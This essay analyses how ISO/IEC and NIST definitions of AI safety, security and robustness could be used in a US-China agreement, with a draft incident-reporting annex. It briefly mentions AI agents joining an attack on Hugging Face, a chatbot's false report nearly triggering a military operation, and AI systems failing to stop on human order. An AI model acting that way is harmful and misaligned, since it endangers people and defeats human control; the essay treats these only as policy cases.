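TS 5723 defines safety as the property of a system that "does not" endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. In adapting this definition, NIST wrote that AI systems "should not" do so. This wording works in a guide, but it would cause two problems in a treaty. First, it cannot replace the word "safety" in an obligation, so it fails the substitution test for definitions. Second, "should" marks a recommendation in ISO/IEC standards, while "shall" marks a requirement, so a government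 could argue that it had promised only to consider a recommendation.

NIST's addition to the definition of robustness is more useful. As Metaverse Law summarises it, a robust system also minimises potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. Under TS 5723 alone, a model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus equally well in forty languages could count as robust. NIST's addition would make it harder to call that model robust, at least if its developer had not expected some of those languages.

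NIST defines security more broadly than TS 5723 does. NIST's definition requires systems to maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent "unauthorized access and use". A customer who persuades a model to answer requests it would normally refuse has authorised access, but arguably makes unauthorised use of it. The same is true of the criminal who used a model to attack a hospital, if the terms of service forbid hacking. TS 5723 clearly covers neither case. If American negotiators agreed to cite TS 5723 for both safety and security, they would accept a narrower meaning of security than their own standards agency uses.

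These definitions are still in force, although NIST is revising the framework. The White House ordered the revision in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, mainly to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them does not affect the definitions from TS 5723. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies, reported in March 2026 that no new version had appeared, and in June the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still described the 2023 version as "being revised".

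### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not apply to statutes.

The order does not change which systems the agencies are writing about. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the United States Code already calls artificial intelligence. The statute, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". ISO/IEC 22989 uses the same phrase. The order therefore gives systems such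 as spam filters a new name, Super Intelligence, but leaves American law as close to the ISO/IEC definition as it was before.

The new name is a problem because researchers already use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, not for ordinary AI such as spam filters. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which in the executive branch's usage would mean a ban on all AI.

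If an agreement between states said "No Party shall develop superintelligence", American officials could explain that "superintelligence" means the hypothetical system, while "Super Intelligence" means AI in general. But the two terms sound the same in a meeting, and Chinese has neither capital letters nor spaces between words. If a translator used *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能) for both, the American delegation would seem to be proposing a ban on its own AI industry.

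Usage within the United States is inconsistent as well. The State Department calls one of its programmes a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times on the same page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to keep it too.

The legal meaning of "Super Intelligence" may also change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, a period that ended on 28 November. If the government adopted a definition that covered only the most capable models, the term would mean something different in a 2027 document than in one from October 2026. An agreement could avoid these problems by defining *AI system* once and stating that the definition applies whatever name a party uses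 at home.

### One European text and a separate law

The European standards committee CEN approved the ISO/IEC vocabulary "without any modification" on 26 June 2023, as EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023. According to its foreword, national standards bodies had until December 2023 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. This rule binds the standards bodies of the 27 European Union members and seven other countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye.

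As a result, Germany's DIN could not keep a national vocabulary that defined robustness differently, whereas China is free to do so in GB/T 41867-2022. No other region has bound so many countries to the wording. But the rule applies to standards bodies and does not bind parliaments. The EU's 27 governments must also follow the AI Act, whose own definitions prevail where the two differ.

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. EN ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary and sets no requirements, so it could not on its own give companies the presumption of compliance, even if its definitions matched the Act's. The draft European standard on risk management takes some definitions from the Act and others from ISO/IEC.

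European engineers therefore have two definitions of an *AI system*, one in their national standard and one in law. Suppose a tax office wrote a program in 1995 that recommends which returns to audit, using only rules that officials typed in by hand. The program is an AI system under a literal reading of ISO/IEC 22989, because it produces recommendations for objectives that humans defined. The AI Act requires a system to *infer* from its input how to generate its outputs, which the tax program probably does not do, because people wrote all its rules. The Act's definition is broader than the standard's for agents that have adopted their own goals, because it does not require human-defined objectives.

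If an agreement used the ISO/IEC definition, the EU might have to report thousands of old programs that its own law does not cover, while an agent with its own goals might fall under the law but not the agreement. European negotiators would probably, and reasonably, ask for the Act's wording instead. Even 34 identical adoptions of the ISO/IEC definition therefore do not guarantee that a government will want it in a treaty.

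### The transatlantic list

The EU and the United States have also tried to write a shared AI vocabulary through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and officials. The first edition of the council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2023 with 65 terms. It lists the European proposal, the American proposal and the final definition side by side, so readers can see what each side gave up.

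Eleven of the 65 final definitions credit ISO/IEC documents, and six of those credit nothing else. A twelfth, *input data*, draws partly on a software vocabulary that ISO and IEC publish with the engineering association IEEE. The two sides favoured different documents. The Europeans proposed ISO/IEC 22989 for terms in machine learning, such as *supervised learning*, while the Americans proposed TS 5723 for *safety*, *robustness* and *accountability*. They treated the three terms most relevant here as follows:

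| Term | European proposal | American proposal | Final definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behaviour" | TS 5723, with NIST's "should not" | The American proposal |
| Security | None | NIST's framework: protection mechanisms, design and maintenance that can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability | The American proposal |
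| Robustness | Technical robustness, and robustness "from a social perspective" | TS 5723: a system keeps up its performance "under a variety of circumstances" | Both proposals combined |

The choice on safety was good. A model that helps a biologist build a weapon has not caused an accident in the European sense, because it works as its developer designed it. The wording from TS 5723 can cover this case if the "defined conditions" include hostile users.

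The definition of security is weaker because it defines security as a set of mechanisms that "can" protect information, even if they fail to. If a thief copied a model's weights because a guard fell asleep, the developer could argue that it had security throughout, since its locks, cameras and passwords could have kept the weights confidential.

Each side got its own definition of robustness and had to accept the other's too. Under one of them, a system is robust from a social perspective if it "duly takes into account the context and environment" in which it operates. There is no obvious way to test for "duly", and a chatbot that refuses to discuss a massacre in the country whose army committed it could meet this definition.

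The experts also set aside 41 terms as "pending" to avoid interfering with laws that either side was still writing. These included *risk*, *harm*, *misuse*, *incident* and *artificial intelligence*, which an agreement on AI safety would be hard to write without. *Validation* was also on the list, although the same document defines it. If close allies had to postpone defining these terms, rivals would probably take a long time to agree on them.

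The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2024, added 13 terms and amended 24, but left safety, security and robustness unchanged. Outside experts had sent in 34 contributions, none of which commented on 24 of the original terms. The working group considered this evidence of "an emerging consensus", which is a generous reading, since the experts may not have looked at those definitions.

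The second edition also moved away from ISO/IEC. None of its 13 new definitions cites an ISO/IEC document. The definitions of *AI system* and *adaptive learning* come from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies and do not include China. The first edition had taken its definition of *adaptive learning* from ISO/IEC 22989. *Autonomy* now has a meaning close to everyday usage, so it would cover a drone that chooses its own targets. *Trustworthy AI* is now "based on respect for human rights and democratic values". The United States and the European Union could agree on that phrase in 2024, but China would probably not accept it in an agreement.

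The list seems to have ended with its second edition, which the council presented at its meeting in Leuven on 4 and 5 April 2024. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported suggestions at the time that the meeting could be the last, because Donald Trump might return to the presidency. The Office of the United States Trade Representative now keeps its *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) in an archive that it does not update. The European Commission still offered the second edition for download in April 2026, but there is no sign of a third. Elections are less likely to disrupt SC 42, because its members are standards bodies and its work does not depend on good relations between two governments.

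### Reasons to consider the committee neutral

Any country's national body can join SC 42, and none has a veto. Americans run the committee and Chinese experts edit some of its documents, so neither government could easily dismiss the vocabulary as the other's work. Standards bodies including those of the United States, Japan, South Korea and India have also adopted the text without changes, though they had no duty to adopt it.

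China now describes itself as a leader of this work. On 24 November 2026, its State Administration for Market Regulation, the parent agency of the Chinese standards body, announced that China had led the development of 78 international standards on AI. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 of these are foundational and the other 49 cover particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. In *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* ("China Leads Work on 29 Foundational International AI Standards"), Fu (2026) describes China's shift from "active participation" to "leading".

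The 78 standards are those on which China has led the work, and they may not all be finished. Most are about applications, which other committees often handle. Leading a project also does not give China the final say over the text.

China presents ISO/IEC 5259-4, a Chinese-led standard on data quality, as its main success. But the standard came from WG 2, SC 42's working group on data, which has had American convenors. A Chinese official at the briefing said that EU bodies use the standard as a technical reference for assessing whether AI systems comply with the rules.

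Xinhua's English report of the announcement lists "security and trustworthiness" among the subjects of the 29 foundational standards. The Chinese report has *anquan kexin* (安全可信), which could just as well mean "safety and trustworthiness". A reader of the English report cannot tell whether China leads on safety, security or both.

### Reasons for doubt

The United States and China have one vote each, while thirteen European bodies acting together could be enough to block a draft. But Europeans often disagree. At Versailles in 2024, for example, Britain objected to a Chinese-edited proposal that most other European members did not oppose. Europeans also do much of the writing. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists the editors of eleven projects whom SC 42 reappointed in October 2020. British experts edited four of the projects, German experts two and French experts two, including ISO/IEC 22989 and the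 standard on formal methods for robustness. India, Japan and China had one project each, and the United States had none.

Poorer countries have much less influence. In November 2024, SC 42 and its joint groups had 17 officers. Seven came from Europe, three from the United States, three from Japan, and one each from China, Canada, Australia and South Africa. None came from Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The cost of travel is part of the reason. SC 42 planned its post-pandemic meetings for cities such as Salerno, Sydney, Vienna and Seoul. A standards body in Kampala can vote on a definition, but it may not have the money to send someone to argue about it beforehand.

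The work takes years and ISO does not pay for it. Companies can afford to send staff, and those whose products depend on the wording have the most reason to do so. It is hard to measure how far company experts dominate because they represent national bodies rather than their employers. But an expert from a large AI company would probably define harm differently from an expert from a patients' association, and the company is more likely to send someone.

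In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also complained that Chinese companies had influenced international organisations in an attempt to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The charge is serious, but it does not concern the definitions of safety, security or robustness.

The United States is no more neutral in its aims. A January 2025 order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Another order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the country leads partly because it has refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". A government with this policy has a reason to prefer definitions that require little of developers, just as a government that boasts of leading 78 standards has a reason to want its own wording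 in them. These statements are good evidence of what both governments want, but they don't show that either government has achieved it.

### Neutral origin and neutral content

These arguments are mostly about who wrote the definitions, who voted on them and who could afford to attend the meetings. For an agreement, it matters more whether the wording favours one party when applied. The wording can be neutral even if the process that produced it was not, and vice versa.

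The ISO/IEC definition of controllability would favour neither China nor the United States even if Chinese experts had written it alone and in secret. It requires only that a human or another external agent can intervene in a system, and this applies equally to Chinese and American models.

One way to test whether a definition is neutral is to swap the parties' names and see whether the verdict changes. If State A's model is insecure because a thief copied its weights, State B's model must be insecure after the same theft. The ISO/IEC definitions of security, robustness and controllability pass this test. The definition of *trustworthiness* also passes, since each state can use it to criticize the other's chatbots. The transatlantic definition of *trustworthy AI* may not pass, because if two countries built identical models, one government could argue that only its own model was based on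 respect for democratic values. The ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness is vague partly because it leaves out such values, which is also why China could accept it.

However, a definition can pass this test and still benefit some countries much more than others. Suppose State A has companies that train advanced models, while State C has none and buys AI from State A for its hospitals. Both promise to protect information as ISO/IEC 27000 defines it, and to reduce risk as ISO/IEC 22989 defines it. The first promise mainly protects State A, which has model weights worth stealing. The second lets State A's companies measure risk against their own objectives, which may have little to do with patients in State C. The narrow definition of an *autonomous* system similarly helps states that build drones more than those worried about them.

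The vocabulary therefore favours countries that develop advanced AI over those that only use it. The United States and China both develop it, so this bias would not stop them from agreeing with each other. Kenya or Bolivia would have more reason to object. The influence of companies and rich countries in SC 42 may have contributed to the bias but cannot fully explain it, because the definition of risk comes from ISO 31000, which ISO wrote for organisations of every kind.

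The proposed guidance on risks in generative AI raises a more specific concern. According to Xinhua, China developed a guideline on this subject with several other countries. This is presumably the ISO draft that counts incitement as a form of "specification gaming". If an International Standard treated incitement as a risk of AI, a government that regards any call to protest as incitement could cite the standard to demand that foreign chatbots refuse to discuss protests. Negotiators should object to the wording for that reason, and equally strongly whichever country proposed it.

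## How an agreement between states could adopt the definitions

A treaty that binds both the United States and China already uses ISO/IEC definitions. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), in force since 1995, limits how far governments can use product rules to keep out foreign goods. Under its Annex 1, general terms about standardization have the same meaning as in the 1991 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary for standards bodies. The annex defines eight terms itself, and those definitions take precedence over the Guide's.

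According to a paper in the WTO's archive, ISO and IEC also took an earlier trade agreement into account when they wrote some of the definitions in the Guide's 1986 edition, and one definition was identical to the agreement's. Negotiators on AI therefore don't have to accept the existing vocabulary unchanged and could ask SC 42 for the entries they need.

One of the eight overrides concerns the word *standard*. The Guide defines a standard as a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. Annex 1 leaves out the consensus requirement, and a note explains that the agreement also covers documents not based on consensus. This omission helped to decide a dispute about fish.

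### Sardines and tuna

European law allowed companies to sell only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, as preserved sardines. Peru exported another, *Sardinops sagax*. An international food standard, Codex Stan 94, allowed sellers to call the Peruvian fish sardines if they added a qualifier such as the country or species. The TBT Agreement requires members to base their product rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. The Europeans argued that Codex Stan 94 did not count because nobody had shown that it was adopted by consensus.

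The WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument in *European Communities* (2002), usually called *EC–Sardines*. The judges compared Annex 1 with the Guide and concluded that the negotiators had left out consensus deliberately. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, a standard from a recognised body does not need approval by consensus. Peru won the case, and might also have won under the Guide's definition, since the Guide's *consensus* does not mean unanimity. But it would then have had to argue about who had objected at Codex meetings and how strongly.

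In the second case, the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2012), or *US–Tuna II*, Mexico challenged American rules on which tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label. It argued that the United States should have used the definition of "dolphin-safe" from a regional dolphin conservation agreement. Annex 1 does not define *international standard*, so the judges began with the Guide, where it means a standard that an international standards organisation has adopted and made public. But Annex 1 defines an *international body* as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The judges combined the two definitions and let the annex prevail where they differed. States could join the dolphin agreement only by invitation, so its definition was not an international standard.

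The judges also relied on a November 2000 decision in which a WTO committee listed principles for international standards. They treated the decision as a later agreement between the members about what the treaty meant. Consensus is one of those principles, so the decision restored, in a weaker form, a requirement that the negotiators had removed from the definition six years earlier.

The two cases show that importing a vocabulary and overriding parts of it can work. In both, the overrides mattered more than the imported definitions, and an agreement on AI would need more of them because SC 42's definitions fit a treaty less well than the Guide's did. The TBT Agreement also had judges. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would probably have none, and even the WTO's Appellate Body has heard no appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

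### Special meanings and two languages

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the general rules for interpreting treaties. China is a party to the convention, and the United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's words have their ordinary meaning, read in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Under Article 31(4), a term has a special meaning if the parties intended one, and whoever relies on that meaning has to prove that they did.

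Suppose a treaty bans "autonomous weapons" without defining the term. State A builds a drone that picks its own targets but cannot change its own goal, and argues that the drone is legal because it is automated, not autonomous, under ISO/IEC 22989. State A would probably lose, because the ordinary meaning of "autonomous" covers the drone, and a vote by State A's standards body in SC 42 does not prove what two governments intended. If the treaty had cited ISO/IEC 22989, the citation would have proved that they intended the standard's definition, and the drone would have been legal even if every negotiator had assumed the ordinary meaning.

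Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties in several languages. Each authentic text has equal authority unless the parties agree that one prevails, and the terms are presumed to have the same meaning in each. If ordinary interpretation doesn't resolve a difference, the reader adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

In *LaGrand* (2001), the United States lost a case that involved a difference between the English and French texts of the statute of the International Court of Justice. Germany complained that Arizona had executed a German citizen despite an order from the court to wait. The English text refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French text uses *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The court looked at the purpose of such orders and held that they were binding.

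The same method would give an uncertain result for *anquan*. If a thief copied a Chinese model's weights, a tribunal would have to ask whether the agreement was meant to prevent accidents or to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. The first purpose would support the narrower English "safety", and the second the broader Chinese word. The parties could agree that one language prevails, but neither government is likely to choose the other's. French would be neutral, but the French version of the vocabulary also has translation problems.

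### When the standard changes after signature

A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 22989:2022", fixes one edition, while an undated one, such as "ISO/IEC 22989", follows whichever edition is current. The TBT Agreement uses both. Its first article says that general terms "normally" have the meaning that the United Nations system and international standards bodies give them, with no year, while Annex 1 names the 1991 edition of the Guide. The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, as reproduced on Lewik, repeats the undated formula and incorporates Annex 1, with its dated reference, in the next article. Because the formula says "normally", a judge can depart from a definition after an unwelcome change.

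Two changes show the difference. SC 42 plans to add *foundation model* to ISO/IEC 22989. In 2004, ISO and IEC moved the conformity assessment terms from Guide 2 to another standard, ISO/IEC 17000, and rewrote them. A trade dictionary published by the Organization of American States (OAS) quotes the earlier definition of *certification*, from Guide 2:1996, as written assurance by a third party about a "product, process or service".

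| Wording in the treaty | ISO/IEC adds *foundation model* | ISO/IEC moves *certification* elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dated reference | The treaty still has no ISO/IEC definition | The old definition stays |
| Undated reference | The new definition applies on publication | The reference leads nowhere |
| Dated reference, with updates by joint decision | The new definition applies once both parties accept it | The old definition stays until both accept another |
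| Definition copied into the treaty | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

A dated reference is safer, but its definitions can become obsolete. The 2004 definition of *certification* also covers management systems, which the older wording does not mention. Under a treaty that cites the old Guide, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might therefore not count as certification.

A worse defect of undated references is that a new edition could bind a government to a definition its own standards body voted against. Legislatures also dislike such automatic changes. American rules on incorporating outside publications into federal regulations cover only the approved edition. For an agreement between rivals, a dated reference updated by joint decision is the best of the four options if the parties want to keep following a standard. Copying is best for a word whose definition they never want to change.

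### Who may print the definitions

A treaty can cite an ISO/IEC standard without permission, but printing the standard's definitions requires permission because ISO and IEC hold the copyright. There are good reasons to print them, one of which is that a cited edition can go out of use. ISO and IEC replaced the 1991 edition of Guide 2 thirty years ago, so anyone who wants to apply Annex 1 today has to find a document that standards bodies no longer use.

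Courts have begun to favour public access to standards used in law. In September 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a non-profit group could post standards online for free once regulators had incorporated them into law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission had to disclose four standards, most of them on toys, because of the overriding public interest in access to the law. Neither ruling binds China or settles what a treaty may reprint.

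ISO lets anyone read the terms and definitions of most standards on its website, but this does not give permission to copy them into a treaty or translate them. Before signing an agreement, the US and Chinese governments should get written permission from ISO and IEC that covers the Chinese translation and publication in the United Nations Treaty Series. An agreement would need perhaps ten definitions, and ISO seems very unlikely to refuse a joint request from the two governments.

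### Glossaries and vehicle rules

States and experts have tried other ways to share technical terms, with very different results.

| Project | Who chose the words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms, 2015 | The five nuclear powers, in a working group led by China | Reference work with no obligations |
| US-Russian cybersecurity terms, 2011 and 2014 | Experts outside government | Proposed definitions that bound nobody |
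| UN vehicle regulations | Government delegates, who draw on ISO standards | Binding rules |
| TBT Agreement, Annex 1 | ISO and IEC, with overrides by governments | Binding definitions, applied by judges |

The five nuclear powers published their glossary at the 2015 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in English, Chinese, French and Russian. It has more than 200 terms, many of them from existing treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The work gave officials from five rival states a reason to keep meeting. But no treaty obligation depended on the glossary, so nobody had to find out whether the five governments would apply an entry in the same way when doing so was against their interests.

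The EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and Moscow State University ran the cybersecurity project. Their experts agreed on 20 terms in 2011 and had 40 by 2014, including *cyberspace* and *cyber attack*. This was an achievement, because Russian officials preferred to speak of "information security", which also covers hostile content, while Americans wanted to discuss only networks and data. Yet when Presidents Obama and Putin agreed in June 2013 to exchange warnings about computer incidents, they did not adopt the experts' list in their statement. They used the phrase "information and communications technologies", which avoided the dispute, and did not define an incident. So far, the Tsinghua and Brookings glossaries on AI and the EU-US list have also served only as aids to discussion.

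Under a 1958 United Nations agreement on vehicle regulations, a country that applies a regulation accepts approvals granted by the other countries that apply it, so a headlamp tested in Japan can be sold in Germany without a second test. An amendment to a regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the countries applying it object within six months. Accepting each other's approvals works only if the countries measure the same thing, so the regulation on vehicle noise requires a test track that meets a specified edition of ISO 10844. The regulation on vehicle cybersecurity instead defines *cyber security* itself, and a separate interpretation document refers manufacturers to the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 for ways to comply.

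Each of the two binding projects included a duty that could not be carried out without agreed definitions. A customs officer has to know whether a tin contains sardines, and an approval authority has to know how loud a lorry is. The glossaries had no such duty attached. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody meant the glossaries to bind anyone, but it suggests that states should agree on what they will do before they perfect their definitions. China and the United States are both outside the 1958 agreement but belong to a parallel one from 1998, so they know how to write technical rules together.

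### Proposals for AI

No government seems to have formally proposed that an agreement on AI take its definitions from ISO/IEC. The closest official proposal is from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which recommended in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that standards organisations, companies and others set up an exchange to keep a register of definitions and standards. A register would help negotiators find competing definitions, but they would still have to choose between them. Peter Cihon argued in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that ISO/IEC standards could support global coordination on AI, partly because WTO law already encourages states to use them. His argument concerns standards in general rather than a clause adopting their definitions.

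The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the one broad treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. It took its definition of an *AI system* from the OECD and wrote it out in full, so later changes to the OECD's text do not alter the treaty. This is a point against treating ISO/IEC as the obvious source, though China would be harder to persuade to accept OECD definitions because it is not an OECD member.

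### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

China and the United States already have an understanding about AI incidents, but it contains no definitions. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

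The two governments disagree even about what to call the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's list of results does not use the new term. Xinhua's Chinese text translates "AI incidents" as *rengong zhineng shijian* (人工智能事件). In everyday Chinese, *shijian* can be any notable event, but Chinese information security standards use it only for an incident and call a lesser occurrence *shitai* (事态). A Chinese engineer who follows the standards could therefore expect far fewer messages on the channel than a Chinese diplomat who reads the word in its everyday sense.

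A near miss that spring shows why the word matters. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?") recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before negotiators discussed AI in New York, though neither government has connected the story to the talks.

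According to Huxiu's commentary, it is still unsettled who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and whether each side may set its own threshold for reporting through the channel. Counts of AI incidents depend heavily on such choices. Huxiu cites Stanford's count of 362 AI incidents in all of 2025 and a British organisation's count of 306 cases of AI loss of control in July 2026 alone. Some of the gap must be real growth, but much of it probably comes from different definitions.

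Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen added little precision. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The two leaders also discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

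"Involved" is an even weaker word than "controllable". A commander who approves a list of a thousand targets in one minute is involved in the decision to strike each of them. In the cargo ship case, humans were involved throughout, and the operation still nearly went ahead.

### A first draft

A lawyer who wanted to turn the September understanding into an agreement, with ISO/IEC definitions, might begin like this:

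> 1. Terms in this Agreement have the meaning given in ISO/IEC 22989 or, if it does not define them, in ISO/IEC TS 5723.
> 2. An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system is not safe, secure or controllable.
> 3. Each Party shall notify the other without delay of any AI incident that could affect the other Party.

It is short, but it would probably not have required the United States to report the near miss with the cargo ship. The chatbot was controllable, and nobody had attacked it. Whether it was unsafe depends on the "defined conditions" in TS 5723. If those conditions included review by a senior analyst, the analyst and the chatbot together worked as they should have, and American lawyers could argue that no danger arose. It would be unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face had to be reported, for the same reasons that it was unclear under each separate definition. Yet the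 United States could have to notify Beijing if a delivery robot knocked down a Chinese tourist in Chicago.

The Chinese text would be worse, because *anquan* translates both "safe" and "secure". "Safe, secure or controllable" would become "*anquan*, *anquan* or controllable", and a sensible translator would delete the repeated word, leaving the two governments with different duties.

The clause could also change meaning without either government deciding to change it. It uses TS 5723 for *safety* only because ISO/IEC 22989 has no entry for that word. If SC 42 added one at the next revision and chose the Guide 51 wording, the agreement's definition of safety would change from the absence of danger to tolerable risk, and an incident that previously required a report might no longer require one.

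### A repaired draft

The repair borrows less from ISO/IEC, fixes the editions and moves the hard decisions into an annex:

An agreement could give "AI system" the meaning in ISO/IEC 22989:2022, whatever objectives the system comes to pursue and whatever name a party uses for it. "Confidentiality" and "integrity" would have the meanings in ISO/IEC 27000:2018. Later editions of these standards would apply only when both parties accept them in writing. The agreement would define an "AI incident" (人工智能事件) as an event that meets a threshold in Annex A, whether or not anyone intended it. Each party would have to notify the other of any AI incident that originates in its territory or armed forces, within the time set in Annex A. Annex B would contain the definitions in English and Chinese, and both texts would be equally authentic.

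Annex A could look like this, with figures that are only examples:

| Event | Threshold | Conditions for applying it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | The developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train the model | Later fine-tuning counts; only the owner's permission makes copying lawful | 72 hours |
| Intrusion by AI | An AI system breaches confidentiality or integrity on computers that its operator has not assigned to it, and either 100 agents take part or a computer is in the other Party's territory | Agents that exchange messages count as one group | 24 hours |
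| Failure to stop | An AI system that runs power, water or weapons continues for more than 60 seconds after a human's order to stop | Time runs from receipt of the order; inability and disobedience both count | 24 hours |
| Help with an attack | A user gets help from an AI system with an attack that kills someone in the other Party's territory or closes a hospital there for six hours | The developer's records show the help; the user's account may be valid | 24 hours |
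| False military warning | Armed forces move against the other Party's people, ships or aircraft because of an AI output that proves false | A cancelled operation counts | 6 hours |

Each time limit runs from the moment when the developer or the government learns of the event.

The new draft covers the cases that the old one missed. Aircraft took off because of the false report about the cargo ship, so the United States would have had six hours to tell China once the senior analyst found the mistake. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, far above the threshold of 100, so nobody would need to decide whether they were autonomous, out of control or acting with intent. The draft excludes the delivery robot and the tax office's program from 1995. A broad definition of *AI system* does little harm when the thresholds determine which cases the agreement covers.

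Translation is also easier, because neither *safety* nor *security* appears in the operative text. The Chinese words for confidentiality (*baomixing*, 保密性) and integrity (*wanzhengxing*, 完整性) do not contain *anquan*. The draft leaves out availability because the Chinese word for it is ambiguous.

When SC 42 revises its vocabulary, the agreement does not change until both governments accept the new edition. SC 27 has already replaced the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, so Annex B has to contain the old definitions in full. The thresholds will need more frequent updates. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could soon miss important models. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to certain annexes takes effect if the executive council recommends it and no member state objects within 90 days. The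 two governments could use the same rule to update Annex A after a yearly review by their engineers.

The revised clause still has problems. If Chinese intelligence stole an American model, the United States would have to report the theft to China. A report would still be useful, because both governments have an interest in knowing that a dangerous model is out of its developer's control, but the agreement should let the victim withhold whom it suspects and how it found out. Exact thresholds also make evasion easier, since a developer could stay below one by running 99 agents at a time. The most serious problem is that neither government can see inside the other's military chatbots. The clause defines what each must report but gives neither a way to find out what the other has withheld.

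The repaired draft keeps only three ISO/IEC definitions, one with an override and two from information security. The TBT Agreement treats *standard* and *international body* in roughly the same way, and this is probably the right amount of ISO/IEC wording to keep. The definitions save time on terms the parties do not need to dispute, but they cannot supply the thresholds, because those are political choices.

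### The case for vagueness

Many diplomats would object that states would never sign such a draft. Michael Byers's *Still Agreeing to Disagree* (2020) discusses "constructive ambiguity", the deliberate use of language that each side can read in its own way, as a means for states to reach security agreements when they disagree about substance.

The 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations between the United States and China differs in its English and Chinese versions. In the English version, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version uses *chengren* (承认), which commonly means "recognises". Each government has relied on the version in its own language ever since. If they had insisted on one meaning, they might not have agreed on a communiqué.

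Vague words have also worked in treaties about accidents. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments completed within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, requires a state to report a release of radioactive material that could have "radiological safety significance" for another state. It sets no numerical threshold, and insisting on one might have made the negotiations much longer. The United States and China are both parties.

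Politics in 2026 adds to the argument, because a demand for thresholds could have left the two governments without even the channel. On the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI.

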